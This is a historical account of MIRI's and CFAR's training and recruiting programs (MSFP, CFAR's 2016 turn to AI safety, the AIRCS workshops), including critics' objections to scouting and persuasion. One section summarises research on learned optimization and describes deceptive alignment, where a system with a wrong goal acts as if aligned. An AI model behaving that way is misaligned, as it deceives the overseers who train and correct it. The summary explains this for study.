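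Judging by their titles, roughly half of the 2019 posts dealt with agents, logic, decision theory or utility functions, topics close to MIRI's agenda. That could be because of the teaching, or because the application form had asked applicants to explain embedded agency. Other fellows wrote about retrieving knowledge from neural networks, about Christiano's approach, and about how suddenly AI might overtake humans. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one group a decisive advantage over everyone else. This gave MIRI a new argument for its own claim about such an advantage, which it had considered the least certain of its four background claims.

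A few titles suggest open disagreement. In 2019 one fellow wrote *Thoughts from a Two Boxer*, a reference to Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, a very reliable predictor offers you an open box containing a small sum and a closed box, which it has filled with a fortune only if it expects you to leave the open box behind. A two-boxer takes both, while MIRI's decision theories recommend taking only the closed box. Another fellow titled a 2018 post *No, I won't go there, it feels like you're trying to Pascal-mug me*. Pascal's mugging is an argument that pushes people to act on a tiny probability by making the stakes enormous, and critics sometimes accuse people who warn about AI risk of arguing this way.

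These posts are decent evidence that fellows felt able to disagree in public while MIRI's staff were in the building, but weaker evidence of how many disagreed. MIRI's own researchers wrote some of the posts, and fellows who hoped for a job had reason to show that they were original as well as a good fit.

### A paper that began at the program

The best-known research to come out of MSFP is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a paper on how a machine-learning system might acquire the wrong goal. A training process, rather than a programmer, shapes a neural network's behavior by adjusting the network until it scores well on some objective. Sometimes the resulting network may itself be an optimizer, which searches through possible plans for the ones that best serve a goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues called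 such a network a "mesa-optimizer," from a Greek word meaning "below," because it sits one level below the training process.

Training does not guarantee that a system's learned goal matches the training objective. If developers train a system to reach the door in mazes where every door is red, it may learn to look for doors or for red things, since both goals earn a perfect score. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a system that learned to look for red things will skillfully go to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues named the task of matching the learned goal to the training objective "inner alignment". "Outer alignment" is the separate task of choosing a training objective that reflects what people want. They were most worried about deceptive alignment, in which a capable system with the wrong goal learns to behave as if it had the right one.

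The paper began at the program. Evan Hubinger said in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals* (2020) that people at MSFP were discussing what they then called "optimization daemons," and that he and several other fellows decided to investigate the problem. Hubinger, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse all published posts on the 2018 writing day, as did Garrabrant, the MIRI researcher who became the paper's fifth author.

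"Risks from Learned Optimization" addressed one of MIRI's worries but did not adopt all of MIRI's way of thinking about it. Its authors called the idea of "daemons" potentially misleading, partly because it made the systems sound human, and hoped to replace it. They also described the problem in terms of ordinary machine learning, which made it easier for people outside MIRI to work on. Their method was closer to MIRI's, in that they chose to argue from theory instead of giving concrete examples. They accepted that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

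Hubinger's own views diverged further. After the paper, he worked with Christiano at OpenAI, and he had joined MIRI by the time of the interview. In it, he called his view "pretty distinct" from that of many colleagues and said Christiano had influenced it. He agreed with them that inner alignment was the main obstacle to making scaled-up versions of current systems safe. Many of them concluded that researchers should look for a different way to build AI, while he thought inner alignment might be solvable and concentrated on current methods.

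MSFP gave him a research problem and people to work on it with, but he did not adopt MIRI's full diagnosis. Before MSFP, he had already read much of the Sequences, around the end of high school, and had run a college club for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. At one of the movement's conferences he met people from MIRI, who invited him to do a programming internship. He attended MSFP during that internship, so MIRI had already chosen him once before he became a fellow.

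## 2016 to 2018: CFAR commits itself to AI safety

CFAR ran MSFP for two summers while still publicly saying that it favored no particular cause, a policy its supporters called cause neutrality. It dropped the policy on December 3, 2016, when Anna Salamon wrote on LessWrong that CFAR cared a lot about AI safety in particular and would now try to improve thinking among "the relatively small sets of people tackling existential risk."

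It is unclear how large a change this was, and Salamon left the question for a later post. One LessWrong user remembered hearing CFAR's plan at an effective altruism conference in 2014, but admitted to having only one distinct memory of this. By this account, staff wanted guests with some mix of rationality, altruism and competence, and hoped these qualities would spread among them until the group contained more people able to solve the world's big problems. If so, CFAR had been choosing guests for their usefulness to the world for at least two years before it settled on AI safety in 2016.

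Nine days after the announcement, Salamon (2016) admitted in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* that she had handled the matter badly with two founders, Valentine Smith and Julia Galef, who had joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organization. She attributed such lapses mostly to poor planning, not deviousness. Her admission is consistent with Leah Libresco's memory of colleagues who taught the same classes for different reasons.

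### Whom CFAR now wanted

Salamon named three groups. The first was graduate students, researchers and project managers in AI and machine learning who cared about safety and wanted to think better. The second was people in effective altruism who were deciding what to do with their careers. The third was "rationality geeks," who wanted to understand how thinking works and how to make it work on a subject as confusing as AI safety.

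Salamon arrived at these groups by starting from the goal of AI safety. She wrote in her follow-up that CFAR had to ask who would improve AI safety if they had more rationality skills, and which of those people could train with CFAR. They included people MIRI would never hire. When a reader asked about people in policy, management and networking who were never going to do research, the reply was that CFAR would love to help them train.

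In its new mission statement, CFAR promised high-quality training for a small number of people it thought unusually well placed to help the world. In the comments on *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* (2016), one reader asked for evidence that CFAR's trainees were better placed than other people in rich countries with the same IQ. Others complained about jargon such as "double crux," "inside view" and "original seeing," and one of them thought it would put off some of the people CFAR was trying to attract. A machine-learning researcher who had never read LessWrong would have had to follow several links to understand the page, so the wording favored people who already knew the group's way of talking, whether or not Salamon intended it.

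### Brier-boosting and signal-boosting

Salamon said that CFAR would spread general thinking skills, which she called "Brier-boosting," instead of persuading people of its own favorite ideas about AI safety strategy, which she called "signal-boosting." She said that CFAR was tempted to signal-boost, like everyone else, but forced itself not to.

A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities a person gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't.

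She argued for this restraint on practical grounds. AI safety was an unsolved research problem, and she wrote that nobody yet had "copyable opinions that will get us there." If CFAR's own views were incomplete or wrong, a thousand people repeating them would be no closer to a solution. She thought the field was limited more by how well its members could think together than by how many people said they supported AI safety.

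LessWrong readers criticized the name. JonahSinick pointed out that boosting a Brier score means making a forecaster worse. Sarah Constantin thought that helping people find the truth without telling them what to believe already had a name, the Socratic method. Salamon told another reader that the term was "just a pun" and that she thought improving people's accuracy was better than promoting any particular view.

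Sinick's more serious complaint was that the Brier score handles small probabilities badly. He preferred a logarithmic score, which he had learned about from an essay by Yudkowsky. The table gives the penalty under each rule for an event that happens.

| Probability given beforehand | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
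| One in a million | 1.00 | 13.8 |

When an event happens, a forecast of 40% instead of 50% worsens the Brier score far more than a forecast of one in a million instead of one in a hundred. Most people would consider the second difference worse, since the forecaster who said one in a million had almost ruled the event out. This matters for AI risk because some of the sceptics CFAR hoped to reach presumably thought the chance of catastrophe was tiny, and how tiny it is greatly affects whether anybody should work on preventing it.

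No scoring rule can settle the disagreement over an AI catastrophe, though, because there is no outcome to score beforehand and it would be too late for anyone to learn from one afterward. CFAR could check how well its guests predicted when they would finish a project, but it could only hope that the skill carried over to AI.

One reader doubted that AI experts needed the training, since mastering a difficult subject already takes some rationality. Another answered with a story about Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their projects will take. Kahneman led a team writing a textbook on judgment that expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that around 40% of similar teams had never finished and that none had taken less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and needed eight more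 years. The sceptical reader replied that if even Kahneman could fall for the planning fallacy, teaching people about it must be useless. Somebody rightly pointed out that he may have been less prone to it than other people without being immune. But the story still raises doubts about CFAR's training as well as the experts' rationality, because Kahneman's team knew a great deal about bad forecasts and did not apply it to their own, even with good evidence in front of them. People reasoning about AI have much less evidence to correct them.

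Salamon had promised not to promote opinions about strategy, but she adopted as CFAR's working model the view in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that general AI would be an enormously big deal if anyone invented it. CFAR's new mission therefore assumed that AI was important, though CFAR offered to be neutral about MIRI's account of the technical problem.

### Pressure to agree

One reader was glad to see AI safety get more attention but expected "even stronger pressure to accept community consensus" on AI, and thought people should think the question through for themselves. The reader wanted CFAR to make rationality its purpose and AI safety one of its projects, even if its activities over the next year or two would be nearly the same either way. The reader thought two separate organizations would be better still, as when Open Philanthropy split off from the charity evaluator GiveWell.

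Salamon agreed that the framing mattered. She deleted an addendum to the announcement describing CFAR's aim as "explicitly AI Safety," and said that CFAR would continue to do some work on rationality for its own sake. She guessed that there wasn't enough money or staff for a good separate rationality organization. Galef, however, was about to start a small project called Convergence, under CFAR's auspices, to hold double crux conversations between effective altruists and people in technology and academia. The project would take no position on AI. The reader remained unconvinced that money was short and thought that any separate organization should get to keep the CFAR name.

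In a fuller answer, Salamon promised that CFAR staff would give students all the information they would want, even if CFAR thought some of it was misleading or might lead them to the wrong conclusion. She also promised that staff would try to introduce students to skilled thinkers of any viewpoint whom they would want to meet, and that CFAR would do nothing that would work less well if people knew the reasoning behind it.

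When somebody said they didn't understand the promise about information, another reader explained it with an example. A libertarian asks a social democrat about government policy. She could give him only the evidence for her own side, everything relevant that she knows, or whatever someone with his preconceptions would find credible. The reader took CFAR to be promising at least the second. The reply was yes, or that CFAR would at least seriously attempt it.

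Few organizations with a mission would make such demanding promises. But the promises cover only what instructors say and whom they introduce, and much of the pressure to agree comes from the other guests. If most of the guests at dinner have already decided to work on AI safety, a doubter will feel outnumbered even if every instructor is fair. CFAR made such dinners more likely by recruiting guests from groups that already cared about AI.

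### Methods that suit the conclusion

The most detailed criticism came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the first minicamps in 2011. The lawyer wrote that if nearly everyone CFAR worked and socialized with thought AI risk was the most important cause, staff would be tempted to discover and teach only ways of reasoning that supported this view, and students would get a stunted set of tools. This could happen even if everyone was honest, because people who worry about AI may think alike in other ways too, and CFAR would never learn what different kinds of people had to teach.

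The lawyer added that groups working on AI risk get almost no feedback on their progress. A group working on global warming, or any layperson, can check the global temperature. A group working on nuclear weapons knows that it is failing if it hasn't secured a single warhead after ten years. Only technical experts could judge CFAR's progress on AI, and CFAR planned to train the best of them and become a source of wisdom for them. The lawyer wondered how many of those experts would still be able to say that CFAR had failed.

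The lawyer did not object to seminars for AI researchers and thought it would be reasonable for CFAR to spend half its effort on them, but that going from half to all would do more harm than good. A defender of the new policy replied that it would help people coordinate. If everyone at CFAR is known to be committed to AI safety, people can make plans that depend on one another's plans, which is harder when the organization claims to be roughly neutral. The lawyer intended to stop donating, as did another donor, who had suspected for years that CFAR was biased toward certain causes and now considered the suspicion confirmed.

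Salamon had conceded part of this point before the lawyer made it. She said CFAR would keep its general workshops because an independent community of varied people doing varied things improved the art of rationality and "increases its integrity." She also planned workshops to fill gaps in the art, and not all of these workshops would start from the needs of AI safety. She and the lawyer agreed that outsiders helped protect the integrity of CFAR's methods, but disagreed about how many outsiders CFAR could lose without harming it.

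Another reader proposed a thought experiment that would have tested this, though CFAR had far too few staff to try it. Two identical teams would work separately for two years, one on rationality in general and one on AI safety, and then each would write a curriculum for the other's students. If the AI team's general curriculum was worse than the general team's own, that would mean specializing had done damage.

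Later that month, Stephanie Zolayvar (2016) opened an online debate titled *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, and Salamon offered a slogan: "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk." She admitted she had not worked out how to say it clearly. She seems to have meant that CFAR would help with AI risk only if it studied thinking without deciding in advance what the thinking should conclude. Scientists defend basic research in a similar way, but a university can protect a physicist whose results are of no use to its sponsors. It is not obvious who would have protected a CFAR instructor whose best new technique made people less worried about AI.

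### Losing the curious sceptics

Several people told Salamon that they wanted CFAR to stay neutral because they cared about AI safety. A general program could bring in people whom an AI program would scare off. One reader described CFAR's effect on the Bay Area as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" (existential risk), and expected fewer people to come if CFAR focused on AI safety.

At least one real guest fitted the description, having really enjoyed CFAR's workshop that May. They had been willing to go partly because CFAR was, or at least pretended to be, separate from MIRI, with which it shared staff and an office. The guest was very sceptical of much of MIRI's work on AI but kept following it, because many clever people believed in it and the guest was "prepared to be convinced." They also found being linked with AI safety socially embarrassing.

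Such a guest was ideal for Salamon's original plan, which was to teach people to think first and bring up AI later. Without such guests, CFAR could still find believers for MIRI at a workshop, but it would have few people to persuade.

Salamon answered that the workshops would continue for now, with about as much development work as before, because she valued an independent community and CFAR still needed the fees for part of its budget. She told orthonormal, a reader who wanted someone to take over general workshops if CFAR gave them up, that CFAR was starting to train instructors and would be glad to help. Sceptics would therefore still have a workshop to attend, but this did not address their embarrassment. Another commenter did not mind if fewer people came, as long as those who did were "selected harder for being relevant to AI safety." That is a sensible enough recruiting policy, but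 it means giving up on the people the objection was about.

The Future of Life Institute was the best example of what a broad audience could do for AI safety. According to commenters, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn attended CFAR workshops before helping to found the institute and organize its Puerto Rico conference, after which Elon Musk pledged $10 million to AI safety. The commenters credited CFAR alumni and volunteers with a large part in this. One commenter, who was undecided about CFAR's new focus, mentioned the conference and Musk's pledge in reply to the lawyer, who was disappointed by how little the rationality community had achieved in five years. All this happened while CFAR was officially neutral, and it had nothing to do with hiring for MIRI. It is unclear how much the workshops contributed, since people with that much interest in the future might have done the same without them.

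### Teaching judgment while looking for recruits

Suppose a gifted mathematician learns to forecast well at a workshop, reads the arguments about AI carefully and concludes that the danger is small. By Salamon's standard this is a success if the reasoning is good, but it will disappoint anyone hoping to find researchers for MIRI. An instructor who wants both good reasoning and recruits will have mixed feelings, and would be happier if the mathematician had reasoned just as well and concluded that the danger was large.

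This hardly matters in a class on estimating how long a project will take, because guests can check their results and nobody's view of AI is involved. CFAR could promote better judgment there without promoting a favored conclusion. That is much harder in conversations about AI itself. The instructor has to decide whether a doubter has found a flaw in the argument or is avoiding an uncomfortable thought, and has no result to check that guess against. An instructor who believes the argument will tend to guess that the doubter is avoiding the thought, and one who hopes to recruit the doubter has a further reason to think so.

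The distinction could therefore hold in the curriculum but not in how staff spent their time. CFAR could have protected it by having some people teach and others recruit, or by giving able sceptics as much attention as able believers. The first would have been difficult with about a dozen staff and volunteers at each workshop. The second would have taken only some evenings, but staff would have spent them with people unlikely to help with what CFAR now called its mission.

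In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), an open question session, CFAR's staff offered to explain why they did a lot of recruiting and education for AI alignment research but "wouldn't be happy doing only that."

### Scouting at mainline workshops

A former CFAR staff member wrote in 2021 that between 2015 and 2018 CFAR was mostly not a route into MIRI, whether measured by total effort, programs or teaching. Exceptions included MSFP, which existed to bring promising people toward MIRI. At its regular programs, CFAR also "kept its eyes out" for promising people who might want to get more involved with MIRI or related work. The writer invited corrections from colleagues but believed the summary was essentially right. The account is believable because the writer admits to the scouting while denying that it was the workshops' main purpose.

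Scouting of this kind takes little effort. CFAR might spend 95% of a workshop on habits, plans and disagreements, and MIRI could still gain a researcher because an instructor had an interesting conversation on the third evening. MIRI was small and needed only a few unusual people each year, so one such conversation every few workshops would have been valuable.

The former staff member did not say what made a guest look promising, but the best guide is probably Salamon's later recollection that she had looked for mathematical or programming skill and for people who thought in MIRI-ish ways. Over four and a half days, instructors would most easily notice guests who were quick in conversation, liked abstract problems and brought up AI themselves. They could easily miss a shy guest, or one who needed a month to think an argument over. Personal problems were also a legitimate reason to attend,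 so instructors could miss a strong programmer who spent the workshop on a failing marriage.

Informal scouting also depended on luck. A guest who sat next to a MIRI researcher at lunch had a better chance of being recruited than one who sat next to an instructor with no interest in AI. MSFP applicants all answered the same questions, and MIRI could later have compared those it accepted with those it rejected. But informal scouting leaves no list of rejected candidates, because most of the people passed over never knew that anyone was considering them.

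Staff who noticed a guest's interest in AI at the end of a workshop also couldn't easily tell whether the guest had arrived with it or developed it there. Guests may not have known either. Vaniver, a LessWrong user, recalled Salamon describing several follow-up conversations in which people said they had made some change since the workshop but weren't sure the workshop had anything to do with it. According to Vaniver, Salamon thought the changes, taken together, were obviously due to the workshop. CFAR tried to measure such effects more carefully in its later surveys.

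Scouting then influenced who was persuaded next. A guest who caught an instructor's attention might get an introduction, an invitation to another event and more conversations about AI, while an equally able guest who had shown no interest went home. If the first guest agreed with MIRI a year later and the second did not, part of the difference could be due to the extra attention, though in hindsight it would seem that the instructor had simply spotted the right person.

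After December 2016, anyone who read CFAR's announcements knew that it cared about AI safety, and the guest from the May workshop had known about the overlap with MIRI even earlier. But a guest who came to work on a habit or a difficult decision would still have had little reason to suspect that the person asking about their career might be considering them for a job.

Accounts differ on whether staff told participants about such aims. Salamon, who later changed her mind about much of how CFAR had related to its guests, said in 2025 that when an aim such as AI safety recruiting affected how she dealt with a participant, she generally told that person. A former staff member who worked at CFAR for three years, until 2019, wrote that certain staff had agendas that they often did not make explicit and that sometimes came before participants' interests. The former staff member thought this had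 caused no problem for more than 95% of participants, but felt unable to give details, so the claim is hard to check.

In 2016 Salamon promised that CFAR would do nothing that would work less well if people understood it. That was a fair standard, and scouting probably didn't meet it. If guests had known about the scouting, some would have tried to impress the instructors, and a few, like the sceptic from the May workshop, might have stayed at home. Salamon says she generally told guests about it once they had attracted interest. That was better than telling nobody, but the other guests still didn't know that anyone had been scouting.

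## 2018 to 2020: the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops

Scouting at mainline workshops could occasionally bring MIRI an unusual mathematician, but by 2018 MIRI wanted to hire several software engineers quickly. It began paying for a new workshop series, AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which MIRI and CFAR staff ran together. Participants knew beforehand that the subject was AI, and most had probably already shown MIRI that they could program.

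### Engineers for research MIRI kept private

MIRI (2017) told donors that it was exploring new research directions alongside its mathematical agenda and was looking for exceptional software engineers to help try out some ideas in software. A year later, Soares described the themes of the new work. MIRI was seeking a new foundation for optimization that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the gradual adjustment that trains today's neural networks. It was also trying to make parts of a system's thinking transparent and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software. Staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language built around mathematical functions.

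Soares presented the AIRCS workshops as one way to compensate for MIRI's secrecy, which made recruiting harder. A programmer could not read MIRI's new research before deciding whether to join, but could spend four days with the researchers and judge how they thought. Meeting researchers is a weaker test than reading their work, because clever and sincere people can spend years on research that leads nowhere. Relying on it also made a candidate's decision depend heavily on whether they came to trust MIRI's staff.

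Soares wanted people who "natively think in math or code" and who took seriously the problem of becoming less confused about alignment. They needed to be about as capable as a very good Google programmer, but didn't need a PhD, a background in machine learning or any research experience. He warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction or MIRI's decision theory would probably not be excited by the new work. Thousands of programmers could have met the standard of ability, so a taste for this kind of research was probably still the harder requirement.

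CFAR had tried something similar in September 2016, when it ran a workshop called "CFAR for ML" (machine learning), which Salamon later described as a one-off experiment. It combined most of a standard workshop with an extra day of discussion about alignment. The Future of Life Institute paid for it, possibly out of its 2015 grant for a workshop for AI students, and MIRI did not help run it. AIRCS started in February 2018. According to the former staff member who summarized CFAR's history in 2021, some CFAR staff developed AIRCS as a more or less independent project that occasionally used CFAR's logistical help, and CFAR put more effort into it over time.

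Salamon estimated that AIRCS ran about nine workshops a year, with about 15 participants at each. MIRI counted eight in 2018. With eight or nine workshops a year, AIRCS had room for 120 to 135 guests, about four times as many as attended MSFP in 2019, although some guests came more than once. MIRI and CFAR had probably run about 18 workshops by the time the last one was held in early 2020.

The workshops were free for guests, and MIRI covered their lodging and all travel from anywhere in the world, according to *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, its web page for the series. Salamon later said that MIRI had paid the direct expenses and lent some of its researchers to help run the workshops. Of the extra money MIRI spent on programs in 2018, about $170,000 went to interns, $54,000 to retraining grants, and most of the rest to these workshops.

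Guests at CFAR's mainline workshops, by contrast, paid $3,900, the price from 2012 to 2020. A programmer with a mild interest in AI is unlikely to spend that much on it, but might well accept a free trip to California. Making the AI risk workshops free made them attractive to people who had not yet decided that the subject mattered.

### Getting invited

People could apply, or a friend could nominate them. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who also helped with recruiting, decided whom to admit. He had been a software engineer at PayPal and the first employee of Triplebyte, a company that tested programmers for employers. Soares wrote that the workshops were open only to people Shlegeris judged "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar," and cheerfully called the judgment arbitrary.

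Some guests were already applying for a job or internship at MIRI. One of them, a French logician and programmer named Arthur, described the steps in *AIRCS Workshop*. He took an online quiz from Triplebyte and then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. The first covered his background and why he was interested in MIRI, and the second covered computer science and included a short programming exercise. MIRI then invited him to a workshop before deciding on his application, and paid him to spend two days on a larger programming problem.

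Other guests had applied only to the workshop. A former AIRCS staff member wrote in 2025 that they believed all or most participants had a technical interview before being invited. "Most" is probably more accurate, since Arthur knew of a woman whom the organizers invited although she did no computer science. She had a doctorate in economics and was the president of an effective altruism group in France.

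Guests did not have to believe in AI risk. In 2019 CFAR described the workshops as being for bright computer scientists "with or without previous interest in AI safety." On its own page, MIRI asked for technically adept people enthusiastic about spending time thinking about AI risk, and a curious sceptic could fit that description. Arthur had told MIRI in his first call that he was not convinced its work was important, and MIRI still invited him.

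MIRI was more selective about how people thought. It looked for guests largely in communities "whose thinking styles strike us as well-suited to these problems," and gave as its example functional programming, the style Haskell is best known for. Functional programmers tend to like abstraction, and many of them enjoy proving that a program must work instead of testing it until it seems to. So MIRI was openly selecting for people who shared its way of reasoning, whether or not they shared its views on AI risk.

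| | Mainline workshop | MSFP in 2019 | AIRCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four and a half days | About two weeks | Four days |
| Guests | About 25 | 31 | About 15 |
| Interest in AI that organizers asked for | None | Serious interest in technical work on alignment | Willingness to think about AI risk |

AIRCS therefore had more opportunity than MSFP to change people's minds about whether AI was dangerous. In that respect it was closer to the first minicamp of 2011, which many sceptics had attended, though AIRCS guests had much more in common with one another and with MIRI's staff.

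### Four days at Bodega Bay

Guests flew to the Bay Area, met at MIRI's office in Berkeley and traveled two hours together to CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, a former bed-and-breakfast half an hour's walk from the Pacific. Most shared rooms. They spent the morning and afternoon in talks, classes, discussions and walks, and the evening on games, a night hike or more conversation.

Most sessions at Arthur's workshop lasted 70 minutes, with 20-minute breaks between them. The staff divided the guests into two, three or four groups and repeated each session until everyone had attended it. They kept changing the groups so that all the guests met. An instructor can hear everybody speak in a group of four to eight people, so staff would probably have noticed a shy programmer whom they could easily have overlooked at a mainline workshop.

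The sessions on AI covered forecasting, various researchers' ideas of what the technical problems were, possible research paths, and the work of MIRI and other safety teams. Salamon wrote that participants in AIRCS and MSFP practiced thinking through whether there was any AI risk and how they would align a superintelligence. In one session Arthur attended, Salamon asked why thinking about AI risk at all might be a bad idea. People suggested that it might help somebody build dangerous AI sooner, and that some people would panic and become unable to do anything.

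Arthur asked a MIRI researcher why nobody lectured on how soon advanced AI might arrive. As he remembered it, the researcher did not want to be the one to explain to everyone that they would die within a few decades. Shlegeris thought Arthur had misinterpreted several people in his account, so the exact words may be unreliable, but the answer fits how Salamon described her own approach. She said she tried to respond to people's curiosity and objections without worrying too much about which way the conversation moved them, and to let them take in a difficult subject at their own pace.

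Salamon said that the groups were smaller than at the 2016 workshop to allow more one-to-one conversation. This was considerate, and probably also more persuasive than a lecture. A participant who asks a question in private gets an answer fitted to their own doubts, from someone they have begun to like, but the other participants don't hear the answer and can't point out any mistakes in it.

The rationality classes took up much of the remaining time. Arthur listed six topics:

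- the "inner simulator," which means imagining a plan in detail and noticing what one really expects to happen
- "bucketing," or mistakenly treating separate questions as though they must have the same answer
- question substitution, in which people answer an easier question than the one they face
- double crux, which CFAR also taught at MSFP
- world models
- Focusing, a technique for putting a vague feeling into words

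Participants tried the techniques on either a personal problem or one related to AI. Arthur did not know how to start on an AI problem, so chose personal ones. The staff quickly adjusted the program, and Salamon said later workshops spent a larger share of their time on AI risk itself or on the biases that seemed to arise when people discussed it.

### Circling

The least familiar part of the program was circling, a guided group conversation in which people describe what they feel and notice about one another in the moment. The former staff member estimated in 2025 that circling made up about a quarter of the content. Arthur remembered two small-group circles on the first two days and a long one with everyone on the third.

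These accounts could both be right if the long circle lasted about three and a half hours, but it is more likely that the share varied from one workshop to the next. That length assumes five sessions a day, which is a guess. Four days would then have contained a little over 23 hours of sessions, a quarter of which is nearly six hours, and two ordinary circles would account for two hours and 20 minutes of that.

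One guest at Arthur's workshop asked why they were circling when they had only four days and were supposed to be talking about AI. Arthur was also puzzled, because he had heard that CFAR usually left circles out of its mainline workshops because they were less effective there. The staff may have thought that people would discuss the end of the world better if they could notice and describe their own alarm. Circling also encourages strangers to trust one another quickly, which would have influenced every later conversation about AI.

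### Staff who came to learn

A workshop with about 15 guests needed several staff members, some of whom were there partly to learn. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer whom MIRI had recruited in 2018, wrote in the comments on *AIRCS Workshop* that he had attended about eight to ten of them. He went partly to find out how to talk about AI safety with the kind of computer scientists and mathematicians he knew, and which arguments worked on them. He had a reputation among functional programmers and did not want to give them a wrong impression of MIRI.

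AIRCS also helped MIRI's staff become better advocates. Repeated objections from able programmers could have exposed weak arguments, but they could equally have taught Kmett which wording avoided the objections. Kmett was also an attraction himself. Arthur recalled that he talked a great deal about Haskell and the theory of programming languages, which Arthur found extremely interesting but which had nothing to do with AI. A programmer could leave Bodega Bay unconvinced about the danger of AI and still want to work with people like him.

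### Interview and enculturation

In the frankest description of how assessment worked, the former staff member wrote in 2025 that the workshops were part of an extended interview process. Staff and participants assessed each other, while the workshop "to some extent" enculturated participants into MIRI and the rationality community.

Staff also tried to help guests on the guests' own terms, for instance by untangling a philosophical confusion or an inner conflict. The writer thought these goals were compatible but sometimes in tension. A staff member might spend days in deep personal conversation with someone, trying to support them, and then agree fairly quickly in a staff meeting that the person had not made the cut. This could feel callous, and the staff discussed the problem at the time.

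The writer believed the staff had handled it well overall and knew of no case in which they had exploited or mistreated a participant. Most guests had a good experience whether or not MIRI hired them, and most of the others felt they had wasted their time. The writer conceded that the staff might have missed subtle problems and invited corrections. The comment appeared under CFAR's 2025 announcement of new workshops, in support of Salamon, whom a former colleague had criticized. Someone defending the program had no need to mention enculturation, so that part of the account is easy to believe. It is harder for a staff member to vouch that nobody came to harm, because guests who hoped for a job had good reason to keep quiet.

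After a workshop, Shlegeris consulted his colleagues before deciding on an applicant. Arthur received his rejection within half a week, and Shlegeris confirmed that the workshop had been the deciding factor. Offers could be for a job or an internship. For a few strong candidates who needed more preparation, MIRI had $150,000 from Open Philanthropy to support three to six months of study, and Shlegeris chose who received it. Others might come to another workshop.

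AIRCS interviewed guests while also enculturating them, so it is very hard to tell how far it selected people who already agreed with MIRI and how far it instilled that agreement. When the staff met on the last day or soon after, a guest who had arrived agreeing with MIRI and one who had come to agree on the third evening might have looked equally suitable. MIRI may therefore have selected partly for how readily people came to agree. An equally able guest who stayed sceptical would have done worse than either, even if the scepticism was well founded, unless the staff made a deliberate effort to value it.

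MIRI (2018) reported that Ben Weinstein-Raun, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars, had attended a workshop, "which eventually led to him" joining the research staff. An outsider can't tell from this whether the workshop convinced him to join, convinced MIRI to hire him, or both.

### What the workshops were for

MIRI, Salamon and the former staff member described the purpose of AIRCS differently. MIRI described it on the series' web page as a place where people interested in reasoning about AI risk could gather for discussion and be introduced to some thinking tools. Salamon told Arthur that it was "not entirely a MIRI recruiting program, although it is partly that!" The former staff member wrote that the workshops were explicitly recruitment programs for MIRI, and that MIRI had said so on its website.

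The web page does not support this, since it contains nothing about hiring or recruitment. A notice at the top dates from 2023 or later, but the rest describes the workshops in the present tense, so MIRI probably wrote most of it while they were running. An earlier version may have been more explicit about recruitment. The page does invite people to apply so that MIRI can "chat with you about your interests and availability," but not many readers would infer from this that staff might later meet to decide whether to offer them a job.

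MIRI was much more open about recruiting elsewhere on the same website. In September 2018 it announced that the workshops were "targeted at potential future hires who have strong engineering backgrounds" and that it had found them very useful for getting to know candidates. Two months later Soares mentioned the hiring bar, though he said the workshops' scope was "wider than simply hiring for MIRI." In its review of that year, MIRI gave first place to good discussions and progress on whether and how to contribute, and said it would find out "in the process" whether participants might want to join MIRI or another group. The former staff member was therefore right that MIRI had said so publicly, but a guest who read the workshop page could easily have missed it.

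Soares's remarks on strategy also suggest that hiring was MIRI's main reason for paying. In the post that advertised AIRCS, he said that MIRI was aiming "simply and only" at research progress, not trying to influence the field of machine learning, persuade people or increase the number of safety researchers. Without outreach as a goal, MIRI would have had little reason to fly programmers in from around the world nine times a year unless it hoped to hire some of them.

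But a pure hiring program would have had no reason to invite people who didn't want to work at MIRI, or to introduce participants to rival research teams. Salamon listed several outcomes that she considered good. Some people went straight to MIRI, while others did safety research elsewhere, came back to several workshops while they got to know the field, or realized that AI safety did not suit them. MIRI paid for the workshops, but CFAR, which had broader aims, supplied the house, many of the staff and much of the teaching. Of the three descriptions, Salamon's "partly" is probably the most accurate for the program as a whole, while "explicitly recruitment" is accurate for the guests who had applied for jobs.

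Soares also recommended the workshops to readers who found MIRI's worldview strange but suspected that they might come to agree with it after enough exposure. If they thought this would happen because MIRI was onto something, and not because everyone there had been "tricked by false-but-compelling ideas," he suggested that they might want to start exposing themselves to it, with AIRCS as one possible starting point. The warning was fair, but readers who had not yet heard the arguments could not know which explanation would be correct.

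### Coming back

In CFAR's public question session in 2019, Salamon wrote that many people attended several AIRCS or MSFP events as part of "a slow acculturation process." She described them thinking about AI risk, returning to an ordinary job or university for some months while the ideas settled, and then repeating the process. In the summer of 2019, CFAR and MIRI ran an AIRCS workshop for people who had already attended one, to take the material further.

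She thought people needed the time because the subject was so disorienting. When somebody asked what CFAR was for, her best answer was that it was a "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios." Singularity scenarios are futures in which machine intelligence transforms the world beyond recognition. She wrote that taking them seriously often caused more confusion than losing a deeply held childhood religion. People wondered whether they could still spend money on themselves, or whether ordinary morality applied when so much was at stake. In one of her examples, someone goes to the beach with friends because a to-do list recommends it as a way to avoid burnout, and finds that the friends' talk now sounds like meaningless noise.

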